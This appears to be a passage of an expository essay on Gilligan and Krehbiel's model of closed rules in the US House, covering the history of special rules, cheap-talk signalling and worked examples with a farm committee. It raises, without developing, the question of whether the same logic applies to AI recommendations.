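# Closed rules as a reward for committee expertise, and whether the same logic applies to AI recommendations

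## What is a closed rule, and why would a legislature give up its right to amend?

A closed rule requires a legislature to either pass a committee's bill as written or keep current law. Under an open rule, members may amend the bill in any way before voting on it. The United States House of Representatives restricts amendments on most of its major bills. A majority of the House must approve each restriction, and it rarely refuses.

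Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (1987) that a ban on amendments gives a committee an incentive to find out what a law would actually do. The majority can then be better off even though the bill favors the committee's preferences. Little in the argument is specific to legislatures. It requires someone who decides, someone else who can learn what the decider does not know, and a difference in what the two want. This raises the question of whether the argument also applies to an AI system whose recommendation a person may accept or reject but not edit.

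### From the committee to the floor

Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills a year, and the House has time to debate relatively few of them. A bill normally goes first to a standing committee, a permanent group of members who handle one area of policy, such as agriculture or taxation. The committee can hold hearings, summon witnesses and have its staff study the problem. If its members like the result, they "report" the bill, or send it to the full House with their recommendation, often after rewriting the whole text.

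The House has a fixed daily order of business, but on most days it sets nearly all of that order aside, as Mark Oleszek (2024) explains in *Special Rules in the House of Representatives*, a report from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Major bills reported by committee usually reach the floor (the full House in session) through a "special rule", which is a one-off resolution about a particular bill. The Committee on Rules, which works closely with the leaders of the majority party, writes the resolution. It brings the bill to the floor, sets the time for general debate, often one hour, and lists the amendments that members may offer, if any. The House votes on the resolution before it takes up the bill, and a simple majority is enough to adopt it. Members then debate the bill and consider any amendments the rule permits. The minority party gets a last chance to move that the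 bill go back to committee before the House votes on passage.

The House Rules Committee's *Special Rule Types* orders these resolutions from open to closed. Near the open end, members may have to print their amendments in advance or offer them within a time limit. What the House now calls structured rules are closer to the closed end and allow only amendments picked by the Rules Committee. "Modified rule" is an older and handier name for a procedure that allows some specified amendments and forbids the rest. The Lower Energy Costs Act came to the floor under such a rule in March 2023, with seven hours of debate and 37 permitted amendments. Fully open rules have become rare.

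In practice a closed rule is slightly looser than its definition, because the committee that reported the bill may still amend it and the minority may still move to send it back. Neither exception lets an ordinary member rewrite the bill on the floor, so it seems fair for theorists to treat a closed rule as a choice between the committee's bill and the status quo, the policy that stays in force if the bill fails.

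### How the House came to restrict amendments

According to Gilligan and Krehbiel, the House gained its ability to restrict amendments through three devices that developed together in the last three decades of the nineteenth century.

The Speaker of the House has the power of recognition, the right to decide who may speak and make motions. Until at least 1857, members could appeal against the Speaker's choice. In 1879 the House accepted a report that left recognition to the Speaker's discretion, and two years later Speaker Randall refused to hear an appeal, comparing his right to the Supreme Court's authority over the law. Speakers increasingly used the power on behalf of the committee members who managed a bill. By 1900 Speaker Henderson was telling the House that he would not recognize a member unless he had some idea of what the member meant to call up.

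Suspension of the rules was an older procedure. From 1822 the House could suspend its rules if two-thirds of the members present agreed, and for decades members used this mainly to move a bill up the queue, after which it was normally open to amendment. In 1868 the House began to allow a single motion that both brought up a matter and passed it. One vote could then pass a bill without amendments and, in several important cases in the late 1870s, without debate. The motion still needed a two-thirds majority, which was hard to get.

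Today's special rule descends from the special order, which needed only a simple majority to pass. Walter Oleszek describes its origin in *A Pre-Twentieth Century Look at the House Committee on Rules*. In February 1883, the Republicans had a few days left in control of the House and lacked the two-thirds they needed to move a tariff bill that the Senate had rewritten. Thomas Reed of Maine, a member of the Rules Committee, brought in a report that let the House suspend its rules by majority vote for this one bill. The Democrats called the move revolutionary and tried to block it by not voting, because the House then counted only members who voted towards its quorum. The first attempt failed, with 120 in favor, 20 against and 151 not voting. The next day it passed, 129 to 22, and the tariff became law. Reed's order dealt with getting a bill into negotiations with the Senate, so it was hardly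 a closed rule in the modern sense. Some later orders allowed only a list of named amendments, some only those that the responsible committee recommended, and some none. In 1890, when Reed was Speaker, the House wrote into its rules that a simple majority could adopt special orders.

Gilligan and Krehbiel connect this history to expertise. Members introduced about 37,000 bills between 1871 and 1881 and about 81,000 between 1891 and 1901, while the country's industry, cities and finance were changing fast. Laws became harder to draft and their effects harder to foresee, which should have made a committee that knew its subject more valuable. The 1883 debates give this explanation little support. Reed wanted to defeat a minority that was stalling, and nobody in Walter Oleszek's account talks about rewarding committees for study, though majorities may have had other reasons for keeping the device.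 Gilligan and Krehbiel claim only that the period is consistent with their theory, and admit that they cannot separate the effects it predicts from those of stronger parties and longer congressional careers.

### The puzzle, and two families of answer

A closed rule bans floor amendments to a bill, and the House imposes it on itself, since the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. The ban seems either pointless or harmful to the majority that votes for it. If its members like the committee's bill, they can vote down every amendment without a ban, and if they want to change the bill, the ban stops them. They also lose little by rejecting the rule. The Congressional Institute's *Special Rules for Major Bills* notes that defeating a rule doesn't hurt the bill's chances and that the Rules Committee can propose another rule. Saving time is part of the reason for closed rules, since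 amendments take hours, but the House could also save time by limiting those hours and letting members choose how to use them.

The older, distributive explanations start with where interest groups are concentrated. Farm organizations have their members in particular districts, miners live in West Virginia, Pennsylvania and southern Illinois, and the elderly are numerous in Florida and Arizona. Weingast and Marshall (1988), in *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, argue that because almost none of these groups commands a majority, their representatives have to trade support. Plain vote trading is fragile. Suppose members who want dams trade votes with members who want a regulatory agency. Once the dams are built, the first group has little reason to keep protecting the agency, and no Congress can bind the next one. Weingast and Marshall's remedy, in a passage quoted in Wikisum's *Weingast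 and Marshall the industrial organization of congress*, is for members to bid for committee seats instead of votes, where the committees carry rights over the policies their voters care about. A closed rule fits this arrangement because the rest of the House leaves the farm committee's bill alone and expects the same courtesy for its own bills.

Informational explanations start from the fact that legislators know what a law orders but much less about what it will do. Harvests depend on the weather, tax receipts depend on the economy, and judges may read a statute in a way the legislature never intended. A committee can reduce this uncertainty, but study takes time and staff, and it gives the committee an advantage over everyone else. Gilligan and Krehbiel quote the political scientist Richard Fenno, who found that House members admired the expertise of the appropriations subcommittee chairmen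 and that the chairmen could manipulate this reputation on the floor. A wary House discounts and rewrites what such people propose, so committee members who expect that treatment have less reason to study. On the informational view, a closed rule restores their incentive by preventing the House from rewriting their bill, but the resulting policy is closer to what the committee wants. Krehbiel later developed the idea in a book, *Information and Legislative Organization*, as a rival to the view that Congress exists mainly to arrange trades.

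The two accounts differ on where the majority gets its reward. In the distributive account, the House loses something on the farm bill and gains on other bills, while in the informational account it gains on the farm bill itself, because the law is better suited to its purpose. This difference can be tested, because a majority that restricts itself to get information should stop doing so when a committee's preferences are too far from its own.

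A third family of theories is partisan. Shepsle and Weingast (1994), in *Positive Theories of Congressional Institutions*, group it with the informational family as a newer departure from the trading tradition. Special rules today almost always pass, usually on party lines, because party leaders write them to hold their own side together, and this supports the partisan view. Neither of the other theories easily explains this pattern, since Weingast and Marshall assume that parties place no constraint on members, and Gilligan and Krehbiel leave parties out of their model.

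### The farm committee

Gilligan and Krehbiel illustrate their model with a committee on agriculture. The policy is a change in government subsidies to farmers. The outcome is the change in farmers' total income, which is the subsidy change plus any change in their income from other sources. Congress sets the subsidies, but the other income depends on prices and weather. Gilligan and Krehbiel attach no dollar amounts to the example, so we will assume that income from other sources will rise by between zero and $1 billion, with every figure in that range equally likely.

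Each player has a most-preferred change in total farm income. For the House, one can use the preference of the middle member when all members are ordered by the farm income they want. If each member votes for whichever of two proposals is closer to what he or she wants, the proposal the middle member prefers wins, because everyone on one side of that member prefers it too. The theory can therefore treat several hundred people as a single decision-maker, "the chamber". It also treats the committee as one person, which is a stronger assumption. Suppose the chamber wants total farm income to stay the same and the committee wants it to rise by $100 million. This $100 million gap is the committee's bias. It reflects a disagreement about what farmers should earn, so it would remain even if both sides knew all the facts.

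Suppose next that the status quo is a law that cuts subsidies by $500 million. An uninformed chamber would choose the same cut, because it cancels the average rise in farmers' other income. The status quo hardly matters under an open rule, since the chamber can replace it with anything it likes, but under a closed rule it is the only alternative to the committee's bill.

With a cut of $500 million, farm income could still end up anywhere from $500 million too low to $500 million too high. In the model, a miss twice as large is four times as bad for both the committee and the chamber, so each would give up something to remove the uncertainty. The committee can do this by holding hearings and using staff time to learn exactly how much farmers' other income will rise. Its findings are private information, so the chamber can see that the committee did the work but has to infer from the bill what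 it found.

The next step in the theory is to find an equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given what the other does, and the chamber's beliefs on seeing a bill match the circumstances in which the committee actually proposes it. Under an open rule, simple trust in the committee is not an equilibrium. Suppose that other income will rise by $800 million and that the chamber believes whatever figure the committee's bill implies. The committee proposes a bill that implies $700 million. The chamber cuts subsidies by $700 million, and farm income rises by $100 million, exactly as the committee wanted. The chamber's estimate would be $100 million too low nearly every time, so a sensible chamber would start adding $100 million to the committee's figure. The committee would then understate the rise by $200 million.

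## How much does an expert committee reveal when its bill can be freely amended?

If the committee understates the rise by $200 million, the chamber can add $200 million to the committee's figure. The committee would then understate by $300 million, and in the model these corrections never settle.

Gilligan and Krehbiel write the outcome as x = p + w. In the farm example, p is the subsidy change and w is the change in farmers' other income, both in billions of dollars, so w lies between 0 and 1. The chamber wants x to be 0, and its loss is x². The committee wants x to equal its bias, x_c, which is 0.1 for the $100 million gap. Its loss is (x − x_c)², plus the cost k if it has studied.

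Without any study, the chamber makes its $500 million cut (p = −1/2) whatever the committee proposes. The chamber's expected loss is then the variance of w (σ² in Gilligan and Krehbiel's notation), which is 1/12, or about 0.0833. The committee's expected loss is larger by x_c², because the average outcome is 0 but the committee wants x_c.

Suppose the committee has learned w and reports a figure r, and the chamber adds a correction c. The chamber sets p = −(r + c), so the outcome is w − r − c. The committee gets exactly the outcome it wants, x_c, by reporting r = w − c − x_c. For any c, it therefore understates w by x_c more than the chamber has allowed for, so the chamber's estimate is wrong unless the bias x_c is zero. The same problem arises with any code in which each bill stands for one value of w. If the chamber could decode the bills, the committee would send the one that stood for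 w − x_c. So if the committee has any bias, however small, there is no equilibrium in which the chamber can always work out w exactly.

Under an open rule, a bill is in effect only a message. It doesn't bind the chamber, the committee faces no penalty for how it words the bill, and the chamber cannot check the finding behind it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Cheap talk can reveal everything when adviser and decision-maker want the same thing, but nothing useful when their interests are exactly opposed. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), Thomas Schelling noted this contrast in 1960, and the cases in between prompted the work that Gilligan and Krehbiel borrow. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a biased adviser in these cases divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports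 only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem stands.

### Why a vague report can be honest

Reporting in intervals works because it rules out small lies. A committee that can name any figure will shade it by exactly the amount that suits it. If the chamber distinguishes only between "a small rise" and "a large rise", the committee must either tell the truth or tell a lie that moves policy a long way, often further than it wants.

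The committee's incentive to misreport determines where the boundaries between intervals fall. If the chamber learns only that w lies in a certain interval, it cuts subsidies by the midpoint, because all values inside are equally likely. Suppose w is on the boundary between two intervals. If the committee reports the lower one, the chamber cuts too little, and farm income rises by half that interval's width. If it reports the upper one, the chamber cuts too much, and farm income falls by half that interval's width.

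Just below the boundary the committee has to prefer reporting the lower interval, and just above it the upper one, or it would lie. At the boundary itself it must therefore be indifferent, which means that the two outcomes are equally far from x_c:

(lower width)/2 − x_c = x_c + (upper width)/2

The lower interval is therefore wider than the upper one by 4x_c. The committee always wants the chamber to believe that w is low, so a report of a low w has to carry a penalty in the form of imprecision. As Gilligan and Krehbiel put it, the chamber heavily discounts a bill with large subsidy increases, since it could correspond to any w in a wide range, and learns rather more from a bill with small increases.

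The same rule limits the number of intervals, N. Let d be the width of the narrowest interval, the one at the top of the range. The next is d + 4x_c, the one after it d + 8x_c, and so on. Together they must cover a range of length 1:

Nd + 2N(N − 1)x_c = 1

Since d has to be positive, N can be at most the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)x_c is below 1.

### A committee with a bias of $50 million

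Take a committee half as biased as the one above, with x_c = 0.05. The numbers here are arithmetic from Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas. With three intervals, 2N(N − 1)x_c is 0.6, and with four it is 1.2, so N = 3. Then 3d + 0.6 = 1, which makes the narrowest interval 0.133 wide and the others 0.333 and 0.533. The boundaries lie at 0.533 and 0.867. The committee can in effect make three statements about farmers' other income:

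- It will rise by less than $533 million, and the chamber cuts subsidies by $267 million.
- It will rise by between $533 million and $867 million, and the chamber cuts $700 million.
- It will rise by more than $867 million, and the chamber cuts $933 million.

Suppose the committee finds a rise of $500 million. If it reports this honestly, farm income ends up $233 million higher, which is $183 million more than the committee wants. If it claims the rise is in the middle interval, farm income ends up $200 million lower, which is $250 million less than it wants, so the committee tells the truth. It would prefer to report $450 million, but the chamber treats every report below $533 million alike.

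In an interval of width L, the outcome misses the chamber's target by up to L/2 in either direction, and the expected squared miss is L²/12. The truth falls in that interval with probability L, so the chamber's expected loss is the sum of L³/12 over the intervals, which is 0.0159 here against 0.0833 with no information. In dollars, the typical miss (the square root of the expected loss) drops from about $289 million to about $126 million. Gilligan and Krehbiel give the general formula:

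expected loss = σ²/N² + x_c²(N² − 1)/3

Here σ²/N² is the loss that N equal intervals would leave, and x_c²(N² − 1)/3 is the extra loss from their being unequal.

A good deal of waste remains. When the outcome lies between 0 and x_c, any change would hurt one side, but with a bias of 0.05 this happens for only 15% of the possible values of w. For the other 85%, both sides would prefer some other policy. If other income is going to rise by $100 million, for example, the chamber cuts subsidies by $267 million, leaving farmers $167 million worse off. Both sides would prefer a cut of between $50 million and $100 million. The committee knows this but can't persuade the chamber, because it would make the same claim if the true rise were $200 million.

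The loss grows quickly with the committee's bias, as the same formulas show:

| Committee's bias | Most intervals possible | Chamber's expected loss | Gain from study, to each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (0.01) | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0800 |
| $50 million (0.05) | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0674 |
| $100 million (0.1) | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0525 |
| $200 million (0.2) | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0225 |
| $250 million (0.25) or more | 1 | 0.0833 | 0 |

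When the committee's bias is $250 million, a quarter of the range of uncertainty, its expertise benefits no one under an open rule. Even if the committee knows exactly what will happen to farm income, the chamber does best to ignore the committee's advice.

Gilligan and Krehbiel warn against using their model to predict whether the chamber will amend committee proposals. In their version of the equilibrium, many different bills convey the same information, and the chamber replaces most of them with its own figure. But the committee could instead propose the chamber's figures, cuts of $267 million, $700 million or $933 million, and the chamber would pass each one unamended. Policy would be the same either way, so a count of successful floor amendments is a poor measure of how much a chamber has learned from its committees.

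The assumption that lying carries no penalty is a strong one for Congress, where members deal with each other for years and may remember who misled them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models advisers who face a penalty for misreporting. They inflate their claims and still don't reveal everything they know, so the penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Choosing among the equilibria

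A bias of 0.05 allows at most three intervals, but there are also equilibria with one or two. With one interval, the chamber ignores every bill, so the committee has no reason to put information into its bills, and the chamber is right to ignore bills that contain none. Game theorists call this "babbling", and every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium. With two intervals, the boundary lies at 0.6 and the chamber's expected loss is 0.0233. Sobel (2007) states in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that, under a regularity condition the farm example meets, there is exactly one equilibrium for each number of intervals up to the maximum, and both sides' expected payoffs rise with the number of intervals.

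Applied papers usually assume the equilibrium with the most intervals because it is best for both sides before the adviser learns anything. Gilligan and Krehbiel do the same. They add that a less informative equilibrium under the open rule would only widen the difference between the two procedures, so the assumption, if anything, works against their case for closed rules.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) point out in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* that an equilibrium being best for both sides in advance is still a weak reason to expect them to play it, because the committee may prefer a different one once it knows the facts. Suppose the committee finds a rise of $550 million. A chamber that ignores it cuts subsidies by $500 million, and farm income goes up by the $50 million the committee wants. In the three-interval equilibrium, the chamber cuts $700 million instead, so this committee would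 prefer to be ignored.

Chen and colleagues propose a different test, based on the adviser whose finding is the last one any adviser wants the decision-maker to infer. In the farm case, this is the committee that finds the largest possible rise, $1 billion, since committees always want the chamber to believe the rise is smaller than it is. An equilibrium fails the test if this committee would rather prove its finding, supposing it could. Proof would bring a cut of $1 billion and no change in farm income, $50 million short of what the committee wants. Farm income would miss the committee's target by $450 million under babbling and by $150 million with two intervals, so the committee would choose proof in both cases. With three intervals the miss is only $17 million, so the committee would rather stay vague, and only this equilibrium passes.

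Chen and colleagues explain why the test matters even though no committee can prove anything. They change the game slightly, adding either a small chance that the adviser simply tells the truth and the listener simply believes it, or a small penalty for lying. As these changes shrink to nothing, the equilibria they examine approach ones that pass the test.

*Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) studies repeated corrections like those at the start of this section. An adviser and a listener keep adjusting to each other, using a fixed, ordered list of messages and a shared understanding that a higher message never means a lower value. Under the same regularity condition, the adjustments converge on the equilibrium with the most intervals. That equilibrium uses only messages at the end of the list toward which the adviser leans, so the adviser still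 exaggerates, but the listener knows how to interpret the messages. In the farm case, the committee would go on understating until its claims bunched at the bottom of the range. The result requires both sides to share the order of the messages from the start, which seems reasonable for subsidy figures.

Antić and Persico (2022) reach the same answer in *Equilibrium Selection Through Forward Induction in Cheap Talk Games*. In their model, players give up some payoff to choose their own preferences, and both sides see these choices before they communicate. Some choices would be worthwhile only if the best equilibrium followed, so the other side can infer from them which equilibrium to expect.

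A similar argument seems to apply to study, which the chamber can also see. With a bias of 0.05, study is worth 0.0674 to the committee if three intervals follow, 0.06 if two follow, and nothing if the chamber ignores the report. A committee that studies at any positive cost therefore doesn't expect to be ignored, and one that studies at a cost of 0.065 must expect three intervals. This extends Antíc and Persico's reasoning, and it is weaker when the cost is low. At a cost of 0.01, the committee would study whether it expected two intervals or three, so the chamber couldn't tell which it expected.

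### Why the committee studies too little

The gain from study is the fall in expected loss from 1/12 to its level in the interval equilibrium:

gain = σ²(1 − 1/N²) − x_c²(N² − 1)/3

With a bias of 0.05, study reduces each side's expected loss by 0.0833 − 0.0159, or 0.0674. The reduction is the same for both because the chamber always cuts subsidies by the midpoint of the interval, so the average outcome stays at the chamber's preferred level whether or not the committee has studied. The committee therefore loses x_c² from disagreement in both cases, and study only reduces uncertainty, which both sides dislike equally.

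The committee bears the whole cost k, however, so it studies the issue only if k is below its own gain of 0.0674, even though the two sides together gain 0.1348. If hearings and staff time cost the committee the equivalent of 0.1, study would leave it worse off by 0.0326 and the chamber better off by 0.0674. By the standard Gilligan and Krehbiel use, the sum of the two sides' payoffs, the committee should study the issue but doesn't. They call this underspecialization, and it occurs whenever the cost is between one and two times the committee's own gain. Above that range, study costs more than the two sides together gain.

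Bias makes the problem worse by lowering the cost that the committee will accept to study a bill. With a bias of $200 million, it will accept a cost of at most 0.0225, a third of its limit at $50 million. A committee that cares intensely about farm income therefore has less reason to study the subject under an open rule than a committee that nearly agrees with the chamber, although it has more at stake in the result. A closed rule adds a reward for study that an open rule lacks, because it lets the committee shift the average outcome toward what it wants.

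## How does a ban on amendments reward a committee for study, and what does the chamber pay?

The reward can work only if the committee knows about it before deciding whether to study. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the chamber therefore moves first and chooses between an open and a closed rule. The committee then decides whether to study the issue at cost k, and the chamber sees whether it has done so. If the committee studies, it learns the exact value of w, the change in farmers' other income. The committee then proposes a bill, and the chamber infers what it can from the bill and sets policy within the limits of the chosen rule.

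In the model, the chamber chooses a rule first and is bound by that choice. In the real House, a special rule comes only after a committee has reported its bill, so a committee planning hearings has to count on getting a closed rule later. The model leaves open whether a committee could trust a legislature to keep such a promise.

Most of the calculations assume a status quo of −1/2, the law that cuts subsidies by $500 million, which Gilligan and Krehbiel chose partly because it simplifies the mathematics. With this status quo, a closed rule doesn't help a committee that skips the study. Neither side knows w, and current law gives the chamber the outcome it wants on average, so the chamber votes down any other bill. The committee's expected loss is σ² + x_c², the same as without study under an open rule.

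### Why the bill reveals what the committee found

Suppose the committee has a bias of $50 million and finds that farmers' other income will rise by $800 million. It wants total farm income to go up by $50 million, so it proposes to cut subsidies by $750 million. The chamber knows the committee's bias, so it can work out from the bill that other income will rise by $800 million. It would like to cut subsidies by $800 million, but the closed rule forbids that. The chamber passes the bill because it will raise total farm income by $50 million, while keeping the current law would raise it by $300 million.

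The committee would have a reason to shade its figure under an open rule, but not under a closed rule, because its bill becomes law as written if it passes. Proposing anything other than a $750 million cut would give the committee a law it likes less.

For most values of w, the committee proposes p = x_c − w, the policy that produces its preferred outcome, and the chamber can infer w from the bill. The chamber learns less under an open rule, where it can tell only which interval contains w.

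### The chamber doesn't promise to pass the bill

The chamber has promised not to amend the bill, but it can still reject it. It passes the bill only when the status quo would be worse. In the example, the committee gets the bill it wants because keeping the existing cut of $500 million would leave farm income $300 million higher than the chamber wants.

If the committee had found a rise of $520 million, it would have wanted to cut subsidies by $470 million, leaving farm income up by $50 million. Existing law would raise farm income by only $20 million, which the chamber prefers, so a chamber that knew the facts would reject the bill. A closed rule therefore gives the committee more power when existing law fits the facts badly than when it is about right.

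A chamber that could make stronger promises could delegate fully, binding itself to adopt whatever the committee chose. It could also commit in advance to how often it would veto each possible proposal. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) studies that second case and finds that a closed rule is the best procedure. Gilligan and Krehbiel's chamber cannot commit to any pattern of vetoes. It gives up amendments but stays free in the final vote, which seems closer to what a special rule in the House does.

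### When the status quo is nearly right

The veto causes trouble for findings near $500 million. If the committee could pass any bill there, it would exaggerate, and the chamber has to allow for this. With a bias of $50 million, the equilibrium works as follows:

| Rise in other income that the committee finds | What it proposes | Result of the vote | Change in total farm income |
|---|---|---|---|
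| Below $350 million | Its preferred policy | Passes | Up $50 million |
| $350 million to $450 million | A cut of $300 million | Passes | Up $50 million to $150 million |
| $450 million to $550 million | A cut of between $300 million and $500 million | Fails, so the $500 million cut stays | Between down $50 million and up $50 million |
| Above $550 million | Its preferred policy | Passes | Up $50 million |

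The chamber rejects every bill that would cut subsidies by between $300 million and $500 million. To see why, suppose it instead passed every bill that cut them by $350 million or less. A committee that found a rise of $450 million would want a cut of $400 million, which the chamber would reject. The committee would propose a cut of $350 million instead, because that would leave farm income $50 million above its target, while current law would leave it $100 million below. Every committee that found a rise of between $400 million and $475 million would propose the same cut. On average, that bill would leave farm income $87.5 million above what the chamber wants, and current law would leave it $62.5 million below, so the chamber would do better to reject the bill.

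If the limit is a cut of $300 million, the committee proposes that cut for findings between $350 million and $450 million. The bill and current law then miss the chamber's target by the same average amount, $100 million, in opposite directions. The chamber is indifferent between them, and in equilibrium it passes the bill. In general, the gap has to be 4x_c wide, which is $200 million here.

Some waste remains. If the committee finds a rise of $400 million, both sides would prefer a cut of $350 million to the cut of $300 million that passes. But the chamber would vote down a bill for $350 million, because it would assume the committee had found a rise near $500 million. Both sides would prefer some other policy for only 15% of the possible values of w, compared with 85% under the open rule with the same bias.

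### What each side gains and what the chamber gives up

The chamber's expected loss under a closed rule has two parts. Outside the middle band, the outcome is always x_c, which costs the chamber x_c². Inside the band, the outcome is spread evenly from 2x_c below x_c to 2x_c above it. An interval of width L adds L³/12 to the expected loss, just as it did under the open rule, and the width here is 4x_c. Since σ² is 1/12, the chamber's expected loss is:

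σ²(4x_c)³ + x_c²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains, and the second is the distributional loss. With a bias of $50 million, they are 0.0007 and 0.0025, for a total of 0.0032, compared with 0.0159 under the open rule. Farm income typically misses the chamber's target by about $56 million under a closed rule and $126 million under an open rule. Most of the $56 million is the $50 million increase that the committee wanted, so the chamber's error is smaller and more predictable under the closed rule.

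With squared losses, a certain miss of $50 million hurts the chamber very little compared with possible misses of several hundred million. The result also holds if the chamber's loss is proportional to the size of the miss, because the average miss at this bias would be about $53 million under the closed rule and $103 million under the open rule.

The committee's expected loss after study is σ²(4x_c)³, plus the cost k. The distributional term is missing because outcomes are now centered on what the committee wants. Without study its expected loss is σ² + x_c², so its gain from study is:

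σ²[1 − (4x_c)³] + x_c²

The part in brackets, multiplied by σ², is the informational gain, which both sides receive. The x_c² term is a transfer equal to the chamber's loss from the tilt in policy, and the committee gets it only if it studies.

When the committee's bias is $50 million, a closed rule rewards study mainly by letting the committee's findings shape policy much more precisely, which makes them worth more to both the committee and the chamber. Studying is worth up to 0.0852 to the committee under a closed rule and up to 0.0674 under an open rule. Of the 0.0178 difference, 0.0153 comes from this added precision and only 0.0025 from the tilt of policy in the committee's favor. The tilt matters more when the bias is larger. At $160 million, studying is worth up to 0.0871 to the committee under a closed rule and 0.0369 under an open one, and the tilt accounts for about half of the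 difference.

| Committee's bias | Chamber's loss, open rule | Chamber's loss, closed rule | Most the committee will pay to study, open rule | Most it will pay, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (0.01) | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0800 | 0.0834 |
| $50 million (0.05) | 0.0159 | 0.0032 | 0.0674 | 0.0852 |
| $100 million (0.1) | 0.0308 | 0.0153 | 0.0525 | 0.0880 |
| $150 million (0.15) | 0.0433 | 0.0405 | 0.0400 | 0.0878 |
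| $160 million (0.16) | 0.0464 | 0.0474 | 0.0369 | 0.0871 |

The committee's willingness to study drops quickly as its bias grows under an open rule, but hardly changes under a closed rule. A more biased committee conveys less information, so its informational gain is smaller, but it also gets a larger transfer, and in this range the two changes roughly cancel.

The chamber's gain depends heavily on what study costs. Take the committee with a bias of $50 million again:

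- If study costs less than 0.0674, the committee studies under either rule. The closed rule still improves the chamber's position by 0.0127, because the bill tells it more.
- If study costs between 0.0674 and 0.0852, only a closed rule induces it, and the chamber gains 0.0802 compared with an open rule.
- If study costs more than 0.0852, the committee doesn't study under either rule, and with this status quo the chamber does equally well under both.

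In the first case, the committee would have studied even without a closed rule, so the rule doesn't serve as an incentive, which is how it is usually defended. The chamber benefits from the ban on amendments only because the ban makes the bill more informative.

A committee can still specialize too little under the closed rule. The transfer cancels when the committee's and the chamber's gains are added, so study is worth twice the informational gain to them jointly, or 0.1653 at this bias. But the committee will study only if doing so costs it no more than 0.0852. A committee whose hearings would cost it 0.1, the example that failed under the open rule, still won't hold them.

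Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that the chamber can see whether the committee has studied, which is reasonable for public hearings but less so for whether anyone read the evidence. The assumption matters little here, because a committee that skips the study gains nothing by pretending otherwise. It doesn't know w, and the only bills that would pass are cuts of $300 million or less and cuts of $500 million or more. It would most like a cut of $450 million, which would fail. The best it can do is propose the existing $500 million cut, which is what it would have got by admitting that it knew nothing.

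### A bad status quo makes the closed rule less useful as a reward

These results depend on a status quo that suits an uninformed chamber. If current law instead cut subsidies by $300 million, farm income would on average be $200 million higher than the chamber wants. A committee with a bias of $50 million could then get the outcome it prefers on average without studying the issue. It could propose a cut of $450 million under a closed rule, and the chamber would pass it because an average error of $50 million is better than one of $200 million.

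The chamber's expected loss is then 0.0858, slightly worse than the 0.0833 under an open rule with no study. If the committee does study, the chamber's loss is 0.0032, as before. The committee will now give up at most 0.0827 to study, down from 0.0852, because it gets the x_c² whether or not it studies.

At this bias the difference is small, but it changes one of the conclusions. With a status quo of −1/2, a closed rule never leaves the chamber worse off when study is too burdensome for the committee to do. With a bad status quo it does, because the committee uses the ban on amendments to move policy its way and provides nothing in return. A closed rule would be a particularly poor idea when the committee won't study the subject and everyone wants to replace the existing law.

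A terrible status quo can leave the chamber slightly better off than a sensible one. Suppose the current law raises subsidies by $500 million. Whatever the committee finds, the chamber would rather accept the committee's preferred outcome than keep this law, so the gap of rejected bills disappears. The committee always proposes exactly what it wants, the bill always reveals w, and the chamber's loss is 0.0025, compared with 0.0032 under a sensible status quo. The chamber is better off with a worthless veto because, when the bias is small and the committee has studied, the veto's main effect in the model is to make the committee's bills harder to interpret.

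### Which committees should get a closed rule

Gilligan and Krehbiel divide committees into three groups by the size of their bias and work out which rule the chamber would choose for each.

The chamber gives a moderate committee a closed rule however much study costs. By their formulas, a committee is moderate if its bias is below about 0.157, or $157 million in the farm example. This threshold comes from comparing the chamber's losses under the two rules. For biases between about $83 million and $250 million, the open rule allows two intervals, and the chamber's loss is σ²/4 + x_c². The x_c² comes from the unequal lengths of the intervals, since there is no tilt under an open rule, but it equals the distributional loss under a closed rule. The two cancel, so the closed rule is better whenever (4x_c)³ is below 1/4.

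The threshold is a ratio of disagreement to uncertainty, so a chamber that knows little about a subject should tolerate a more biased committee. If farmers' other income could rise by anything up to $2 billion, a committee could have a bias of about $315 million and still count as moderate. The threshold also depends somewhat on how losses are measured, and would be about $146 million if they were proportional to the size of the miss.

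For an extreme committee, with a bias between about 0.157 and 0.20, the chamber's choice of rule depends on the cost of study. Take a bias of $160 million. If study costs 0.02, the committee studies under both rules, and the chamber's loss is 0.0464 under the open rule and 0.0474 under the closed rule. The chamber slightly prefers the open rule because the committee would study anyway. If study costs 0.05, the committee studies only under the closed rule, since the most it will bear under the open rule is 0.0369. The chamber's loss is then 0.0474 under the closed rule and 0.0833 under the open rule. So the same committee might get an open rule on a simple subject and a closed rule on a difficult one.

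A committee with a bias above about 0.20 always gets an open rule, because the bias in its bills would hurt the chamber more than the information in them would help, even if the chamber would otherwise have no information at all. At the boundary, the informational gain, σ²[1 − (4x_c)³], equals the loss from the bias, x_c².

The same boundary marks the start of what Gilligan and Krehbiel call overspecialization, in which a committee studies even though the cost exceeds the joint gain to the committee and the chamber. With a bias of $220 million, the formulas imply that the committee will study at any cost up to 0.0749, while the joint gain is only 0.0531. If study costs 0.06, the committee goes ahead and is better off by 0.015, while the chamber is worse off by 0.022. The committee studies to gain influence, and the information is a by-product. From the outside this can look like diligence,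 since it consists of hearings, reports and a well-staffed committee.

The committee weighs the cost of study against its own gain, so it overspecializes only when its gain is larger than the combined gain of the committee and the chamber, which means the chamber loses from the study. A chamber that chose its own procedure would not offer a closed rule in that case. The problem would arise if someone else chose the procedure, such as party leaders who shared the committee's views.

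### The upper threshold doesn't hold up

The closed-rule formulas assume that the middle band, where the bill does not reveal w, lies within the range of possible values. The band runs from 1/2 − 3x_c to 1/2 + x_c, so its lower end reaches zero when x_c is 1/6, or about $167 million. At larger biases, the formulas include values of w that cannot occur.

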